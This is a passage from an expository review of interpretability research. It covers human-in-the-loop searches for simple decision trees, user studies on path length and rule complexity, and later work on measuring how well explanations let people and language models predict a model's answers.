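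That proof does not cover the search by Lage and colleagues, who kept κ at 1 because they found it worked well. For 500 options and a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, the proof's formula gives a κ of about 4.2 in the first round and 5.2 in the tenth. A long-run guarantee would mean little here anyway, because the search stops after ten rounds.

A NIPS reviewer doubted that the distance captures the right kind of similarity. In the reviewer's example, one linear model uses a few features, and another uses the same features plus many more with tiny weights. The second takes a person much more work to follow, but the distance between them is small. Trees can have the same problem. If a tree has 30 tests and the last 27 barely improve its splits, its feature importances are almost the same as those of a tree with only the first three. The Gaussian process would then predict that people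 take about equally long with both.

### Showing people a neural network

Because nobody can work through a whole network by hand, Lage and colleagues planned to show people a separate small tree for each input, which imitates the network only near that input. Their procedure for an input x is as follows:

1. Find the 20 training examples closest to x and use their spread to sample 10,000 artificial points around x.
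2. Run the network on each point and record whether its prediction is the same as for x.
3. Fit trees of increasing depth to these answers, and stop at the first one that is right on at least 90% of the points set aside for checking. The maximum depth is 10.

This works only when x is near the network's decision boundary. Anywhere else, the network gives all the artificial points the same label, so a tree has nothing to separate. Lage and colleagues count such inputs as taking no time, so each one gets the highest possible score. People need to answer questions only about inputs near the boundary, and a program can find out how common those are.

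A network's average score is the cap minus b × T, where b is the share of inputs near the boundary and T is the mean response time for those inputs. With a cap of 60 seconds, a network with 30% of inputs near the boundary and a mean time of 20 seconds scores 54. So does a network with 60% near the boundary and a mean time of 10 seconds. The method treats the two as equally easy, although people take twice as long, on average, with each of the first network's trees.

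A good score under this procedure does not make a network human-simulatable. To learn whether an input is near the boundary, someone has to run the network on thousands of points around it. The local tree also predicts only whether the answer matches the network's answer for x, so someone must already have run the network on x. A single distilled tree requires neither step. One NIPS reviewer pointed out that a network with simple local explanations can still be opaque as a whole, and another was not convinced that easy local trees mean an easy network.

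The results also depend on how large an area the artificial points cover. Lage and colleagues tried nine combinations of the settings that control this, and mostly the same networks came out best. The largest differences arose when networks were compared by the number of nodes in their local trees, and these all involved the widest area, which the main experiments did not use.

### Simulations with proxies in place of people

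Before timing anyone, Lage and colleagues simulated the method by pretending that a computable proxy was the true measure of human ease. They used four proxies:

- the average path length
- the average number of different features on a path
- the number of nodes in the tree
- the number of features used anywhere in the tree

Choosing the tree with the shortest paths can give a different model from choosing the one with the fewest features. One census tree might test only age and working hours but need five tests for most people. Another might use eight features across its branches but classify most people in two tests.

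"Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior" compares proxies in pairs, taking the best model by one and finding its rank by the other. A rank of 0 means that no model was better, so the two proxies agree. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked very badly by another, though the ranks appear only in a plot, with a scale marked up to 400. Someone who optimizes path length when people care about the number of features could therefore miss the best tree by a wide margin. The disagreements on the synthetic data followed a very different pattern from those on the real datasets, so artificial tasks may be a poor guide to which proxy to use.

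Lage and colleagues next used a simulation to test whether a few measurements are enough. A user study can cover only a handful of inputs, while a program can calculate a proxy for thousands. They found that the right measure, calculated on a small sample of inputs, could identify good models better than the wrong measure calculated on 1,000. The networks needed larger samples than the trees.

This result makes user studies look somewhat more reliable than they are. Errors in the simulation came only from the choice of inputs, but real response times also vary between people and from moment to moment. For trees, two of the four proxies, the number of nodes and the number of features used, could have no error because they don't depend on which inputs are sampled.

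They also tested the search using each proxy in place of human response time. They ran ten rounds of the search from 100 random starting points and compared the results with 1,000 random draws of ten models. The search found better models than random drawing for all four proxies on the mushroom, census and forest data. Random drawing is a fairly strong baseline, since on average only about 45 of the 500 models are better than the best of ten drawn at random, if there are no ties. They tested the method on neural networks only with the forest data, and no people took part in that test.

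### Timing people on decision trees

Lage and colleagues then ran the search with real response times on the census and mushroom data. The participants were machine-learning researchers, seven for the census trees and nine for the mushroom trees. In each round, they answered eight questions about one tree. For each question, they saw a drawing of the tree and a list of values for its features, and had to give the tree's prediction. The design closely followed a study by Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, in which people checked whether an output agreed with a set of rules.

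After ten rounds, the participants took two more quizzes about trees that a program had chosen for comparison, one with the shortest average path and the other with the fewest features. Each participant answered 96 questions in total, apart from a few that a technical error duplicated or lost.

Response times fell over the ten rounds on both datasets and ended close to those for the two comparison trees. None of the differences were statistically significant, which Lage and colleagues attribute to the small number of participants.

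The fall could also have come from practice. Everyone saw the same eight examples in every round, and any two mushroom trees with at least 95% accuracy give the same answer for at least 90% of mushrooms, so participants might have started to remember the answers. To check this, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became about two seconds faster. They consider this small compared with the improvement in the search, but one person's result doesn't show how much others would improve. A better check would have been to give a second group ten quizzes about randomly chosen trees. The two comparison trees always came last, so practice would have helped with them too, and the search may have done slightly better against them than the times suggest.

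The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data. The algorithm had access only to response times, not to any of these proxies. Lage and colleagues conclude that different kinds of simplicity matter for different datasets.

This is the most interesting result for tree regularization because it suggests that path length may be the right proxy for only some tasks. But it rests on a single run for each dataset, and the differences could be due to chance. The starting point can affect the result of a search, so the simulations started each search from 100 different places. Another run with people might also have ended at a different tree. The two groups also had different numbers of participants, so individual habits may have affected the results. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) pursues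 that possibility by choosing among equally accurate interpretable models to suit individual users.

In a more direct comparison on the census data, reported in the preprint, eight researchers answered 16 questions about each of two trees, one with the shortest average path and one with the fewest features. They were generally faster with the tree that had the fewest features. A NIPS reviewer replied that the times varied too much to support a firm claim and that the two kinds of tree seemed to do equally well in the main experiment. The published paper leaves this comparison out of its main results.

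### The Mechanical Turk pilot

Lage and colleagues first hoped to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a pilot, they paid each participant $2 to answer 16 questions about a single tree. They excluded anyone who failed the practice questions or who took less than 5 seconds or more than 5 minutes on any question.

| Tree | Participants | Mean time (standard error) | Median time |
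|---|---|---|---|
| Medium average path length | 33 | 31.6 s (3.0) | 26.9 s |
| High average path length | 24 | 30.9 s (2.3) | 30.3 s |

People's mean time was slightly shorter with the longer-path tree, but their median time was slightly shorter with the medium-path tree. The standard errors are several times larger than the 0.7-second difference between the means, so the pilot does not show which tree is easier.

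More participants would make the estimates more precise, but the cost rises quickly. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search with groups of this size would cost around $1,000. Such a search would still miss moderate differences. The standard errors imply that individual times had a standard deviation of roughly 15 seconds. With that much variation, a study would need about 390 people per tree to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-second difference at the usual significance level. At $2 per person, this would cost nearly $800 per tree.

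Much of the variation came from differences between people. Each tree had its own group, because bringing the same people back every time the search chose a new tree would have been hard. If one person usually takes 15 seconds per question and another takes 40, a difference of 3 seconds between trees is hard to see when each person works with only one tree. In the main experiments, the same researchers worked with every tree, so their usual speed affected the times for all the trees equally. Lage and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the variation. They recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model, who are likely to be more patient and know the task better.

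For a hospital, that would mean asking doctors to answer 80 questions in ten rounds. At 15 seconds per question, this would take 20 minutes, which is little time to spend on a model that doctors will use every day. However, the pilot and the main experiments suggest that a few doctors would not be enough to tell two similar trees apart.

### Whether people were needed

A NIPS reviewer's main criticism was that no tree chosen with human feedback did better than a tree chosen by a simple proxy. A program can find the tree with the fewest features or the shortest paths in seconds, without any participants. Lage and colleagues replied that their results could be seen as evidence for using these proxies in future. The reviewer agreed but noted that a more direct and probably easier way to get this evidence is to give people trees that differ in path length or number of features and compare how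 well the people do.

The search is more useful when nobody knows which proxy to trust. The choice is then among four trees, each best by a different proxy. If one of the proxies is close to the truth, timing people on just those four trees would settle the choice with fewer quizzes than a ten-round search. A full search is worth the effort only if people find some trees easy for reasons that none of the proxies capture, and the two human runs gave no sign of such a tree.

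The human experiments in this work did not test that possibility for neural networks, because all the participants worked with decision trees. Local trees were used only in simulations, so it is unknown whether people would find some networks' local trees easier than others', or whether their response times would be consistent enough to guide the search.

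## What user studies show about path length, and later training on user performance

In the tree regularization papers, average path length is both what training reduces and the main measure of success. Only the tree penalty reduces path length directly, so the comparisons with other penalties favored it, just as counting non-zero weights would have favored an L1 penalty. The plots of AUC against path length do show that the penalty works, which was not obvious because the surrogate's estimates can be rough. The only evidence in the papers on whether people find the resulting models easier to follow is clinicians' comments on printed trees.

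Path length might be the wrong thing to shorten. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, remarked that nobody knew whether fewer nodes or shorter average paths mattered more to people. The 2018 search that timed researchers on decision trees had too few participants to settle this. Several larger studies are relevant, but none used tree-regularized networks.

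### Path length in decision trees

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested 69 data-mining researchers, students and other computer specialists, 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, and had 3 to 11 leaves and two to four branches at each test. The researchers also varied question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer the question. When the question is to classify one animal, question depth is that animal's path length.

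Greater depth made people significantly slower at classifying animals in 13 of 18 comparisons and led them to rate the questions as harder in 16. Depth did not affect accuracy, probably because the task was so easy that people answered correctly 97.6% of the time. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but less consistently, and only when the question required more than a test or two. Path length therefore seems to be a better proxy than tree size for how hard it is to work out a single prediction by hand.

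The advantage shrinks when people have to do more than classify. In one task, they had to find an unusual property of a class, such as that a type of bird cannot fly, which meant reading much of the tree. Only 72.8% of the answers were correct, and the number of leaves mattered almost as much as depth. For a doctor, checking a distilled tree for mistakes is more like this task than like classifying one patient.

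Piltaver and colleagues also had people rate how comprehensible 11 whole trees were, and compared the average ratings with various measures of complexity. Rated difficulty had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with the depth of the deepest leaf. It had a correlation of 0.94 with another measure, which is the sum of the number of branches at each test on the way to a leaf, averaged over all the cases. This measure is exactly twice the average path length when every test has two branches, but some of the rated trees had tests with more, and the researchers did not report a correlation for average path length itself. With 11 trees, the difference between 0.94 and 0.97 is too small to show which measure is better.

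People's opinions also depended heavily on things that path length doesn't measure. In side-by-side comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92. They preferred meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54, and a graphical layout to plain text by 2.31. Drawing a tree well may therefore help about as much as removing more than half of its leaves, and it doesn't reduce accuracy.

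The other large study of trees included people without technical training. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each person worked out the prediction of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The forms for the last two led people through every multiplication and sum. Participants then said what each model would predict after a small change to the input. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

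| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with trees, but almost a quarter of them still got the tree's prediction wrong. When asked what the neural network would predict after the input changed, people did no better than guessing, and some had spent more than half an hour on the original prediction. The comparison may favor trees somewhat, because people answering this second question could trace a new path through the same drawing, but the forms for the other models had no blanks for redoing the arithmetic.

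Slack and colleagues wanted a single measure of effort for all three kinds of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to make each prediction. In their example, a tree needs 17 operations to reach a leaf after five tests and 32 after ten. Each test adds three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. For trees, the count is three times the path length plus two, so this study also tests path length.

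People took longer and made more mistakes with trees as the count rose. This is the most direct evidence that shorter paths help people simulate a model correctly as well as quickly. The study did not hold the rest of the tree constant, so longer paths may have been harder partly because they belonged to larger trees. For logistic regression and neural networks, the count had no clear relationship with accuracy.

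The two studies disagree about whether longer paths cause errors in simple classification. One likely reason is that most of the people in Piltaver's study had some training in data mining, and none of its questions involved a path longer than seven tests. A hospital that wants to know how long the paths in its trees can be would have to test its own staff.

### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

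Two further studies used decision sets instead of trees to measure which kinds of complexity slow people down most. A decision set is a list of if-then rules that a person scans for the one that applies. Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 452 who passed practice questions. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), by Lage, Chen and colleagues, reports a second round with 900 recruits, of whom 367 remained. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

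Both studies varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's conclusion, how often the features of the case appeared in the rules, and the number of new concepts. For example, one rule might define "windy" aliens as those coughing or checking the news, and a later rule might recommend fruit for windy aliens on weekends. Without the new concept, the later rule would use "coughing or checking the news" in place of "windy".

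In the first study, people checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In the second, people also worked out a recommendation and decided whether altering one feature would make a recommendation right or wrong. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time taken to answer correctly, with the food version first and the medical version second.

| Change | Narayanan and colleagues (2018) | Lage and colleagues (2019) |
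|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in the conclusions | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the case's features | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people most in both studies. Repetition had little effect, and in the 2019 study that effect was not statistically significant. The time added by each extra line fell by about two-thirds between the studies, so the exact delays are unlikely to apply to other models or tasks.

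The results give some indirect support to penalizing path length instead of tree size. People needed every new concept to reach the answer, so a new concept resembles an extra test on the path. They could usually scan and skip an extra line, so it resembles a branch that the patient's path does not enter. A new concept added about 1.4 to 2.2 times as much time as an extra line in the 2018 study, and five to six times as much in the 2019 study. If this loose analogy holds, lengthening the path slows people more than adding a branch elsewhere, though how much more is uncertain.

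Lage and colleagues expected names for new concepts to save people time, but the names slowed them down. The researchers suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. Inventing features for a tree to test may likewise shorten its paths but make it slower to use. For example, a tree might test a new "instability index" instead of testing blood pressure and heart rate separately. A familiar concept may well not slow people down, since a doctor doesn't have to look up what "fever" means.

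Complexity had much less effect on accuracy than on time. In the medical version of the 2018 study, people made slightly more mistakes when there were more lines and slightly fewer when there were more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues speculate that some kinds of difficulty make people think more carefully. In the 2019 study, none of the effects of complexity on accuracy were statistically significant. Participants in both studies were told to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably slowed them down instead of causing mistakes, but it might cause mistakes for a doctor in a hurry.

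The type of question affected accuracy more than the complexity of the rules did. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a change than to work out a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were about 30% to 80% lower. The argument for simulatable models in medicine relies partly on such what-if questions, and good results on plain simulation may overstate how well people can answer them.

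Satisfaction mostly followed response time. In the 2019 study, each new concept added about 0.2 points to difficulty ratings on a five-point scale, and each extra line added 0.05. Ratings would be a much easier way to evaluate models than timing people, but Lage and colleagues warn that workers paid a fixed fee may like whatever lets them finish sooner. The practice questions excluded more than half of the recruits, so the results apply to people already comfortable with this kind of logic.

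### When an easy model is not what people want or need

Doctors may dislike a short tree even if they find it easy to follow. In a review of data mining in medicine, Lavrač (1999) describes a study in which a specialist examined decision trees for the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases. The pruned trees were short and significantly more accurate than medical experts. The specialist complained that they "didn't tell enough", put back some of the pruned branches, and preferred the larger trees even though they were less accurate.

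Lavrač reports similar reactions from other physicians, who typically disliked short trees and short rules. They preferred naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every available feature, because it seemed closer to their own reasoning. These are anecdotes about a few doctors, but they suggest that a stronger tree penalty could make doctors less willing to use a model even as it makes the model faster to simulate. Measuring response times alone would not detect this reluctance.

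Easier simulation does not necessarily lead to better decisions either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The researchers chose the apartments so that the two models' predictions agreed on all the ordinary ones, so only the presentation differed.

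For each apartment in the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the eight-feature model with its coefficients did worst, even compared with people who couldn't see the coefficients. Showing people how a model works can therefore make its predictions harder to guess if there is too much to take in.

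The people who were best at simulating the model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although following them would have improved their estimates. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

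Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note about its unusual layout, the difference between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't essentially disappeared. People who saw the coefficients also did better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model. A hospital could copy this by asking doctors for their own assessment before showing them the tree.

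The finding weakens the argument that a doctor who works through a model will notice when a step is wrong, as in the case of asthma and pneumonia. The participants could see the step that caused the error, but this didn't help them notice it. However, they were laypeople estimating one price after another. An expert auditing a model with no patient waiting may notice more.

### Training on people's responses

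If path length only partly captures what helps people, an alternative is to train on their responses. Collecting responses during gradient descent is impractical, so the methods that followed the 2018 search use small amounts of feedback or train a second model to imitate the user.

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) addresses data with too many features for any short model to use directly. Its method groups features into concepts and predicts the label from the concepts. Users say whether a given feature belongs to a concept, for example whether an insulin prescription belongs to "diabetes". The model is then trained to find concepts that agree with these answers and also predict the label well. In tests that included a clinical task, the method needed much less feedback than methods that ask users to label whole examples, and its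 predictions were about as accurate as those of other transparent models. However, the feedback came from simulated users, so the tests do not show that real people find the models easier to follow.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) collected feedback from real users for *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*. A user sees two models at a time, written as formulas, and picks the less complex one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for formulas that have low error and that the network predicts this user will find simple. The search produces formulas ranging from simple to more accurate, so users can decide how much accuracy to give up. In experiments with 61 participants, the learned estimates sometimes differed greatly from one person to another. Participants also tended to prefer formulas found with the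 personalized estimates to those found with a general measure of complexity. They were choosing the formula that looked simpler, which may not be the one they can work through faster or with fewer mistakes.

*Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2021), by Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues, optimizes the decisions people make. An algorithm turns each case into a visual display, and a person looks at it and decides. In one experiment, the algorithm turned loan applications into cartoon faces. Training requires an estimate of how a small change to the display would change people's decisions, but people provide no gradient. A second network therefore learns to imitate their decisions, much as the surrogate in tree regularization learns to estimate path length. Training alternates between collecting new decisions, updating the second network and improving the display.

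This method involves no separate loss of accuracy, because it directly optimizes the accuracy of people's decisions. It also drops simulatability as a goal. Someone could use the faces to approve the right loans without knowing how the algorithm drew them, and so be unable to check the algorithm for bias.

*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, a 2023 workshop paper, applies the same idea to decision trees. It models how well users understand decision rules and optimizes trees accordingly. In an additional experiment with data on Crohn's disease, users' understanding and classifications both improved significantly.

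All methods that rely on a learned imitation of the user share a weakness with tree regularization's surrogate. The search moves toward models that score highly on the imitation, even when those scores are wrong. New answers from people can correct these errors, but collecting them takes far more effort than fitting another tree.

### Explanations that make a language model predictable

Nobody can work through a large language model by hand, but someone who has read its explanation of one answer might be able to predict its answers to other questions. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced a measure of this called counterfactual simulatability. A person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation. For each new question x′, the person either infers what the model would answer or concludes that the explanation does not settle it. Chen and colleagues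 evaluate the explanation in two ways:

- Precision is the share of the person's inferences that match the model's actual answers.
- Generality is high when the explanation allows inferences about a wide variety of questions.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would infer that the model will also say that starfish swim. If the model says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both of its answers are correct. The example also shows how the two measures can conflict. An explanation that mentioned only dolphins would not mislead readers about starfish, but it would allow few inferences. For tasks such as summarizing news, a reader can't infer the exact wording from an explanation but may be able to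 infer which events the summary will include.

This is a looser standard than human simulatability as Lipton defined it. The reader does not carry out the model's calculation, and a good score does not show that the explanation describes that calculation. The standard resembles fidelity, but uses the reader's inferences instead of a distilled tree's predictions.

Readers can often guess a model's answer without any explanation, for instance by assuming it will be correct. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares predictions made with and without the explanation. If a reader correctly predicts 70% of the answers without it and 74% with it, the explanation has improved accuracy by four percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with human users and with language models as judges.

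Using a language model as the reader makes training on this measure possible, because a program can collect thousands of predictions without recruiting anyone. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A simulator model reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. The simulator's instructions warn that the first model makes mistakes, so always predicting the correct answer will not work, and human readers may need the same warning.

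*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two language models, one much larger than the other, to explain what would change their behavior. It then tested whether the explanations helped five simulators, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to the far more capable Opus 4.8, predict that behavior. Before training, the explanations did not improve the simulators' predictions. After training, they helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Mayne and colleagues (2026) had reported a positive effect of explanations, possibly because their tasks were different.

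The disagreement among simulators is a reason not to use any one of them in place of people. An explanation that helps one simulator and misleads another cannot have the same effect on every human reader, and we can't tell from a simulator's size which readers it resembles. To find out, researchers need to give people and simulators the same explanations and compare their predictions case by case, because two groups can have the same average accuracy while making different mistakes.
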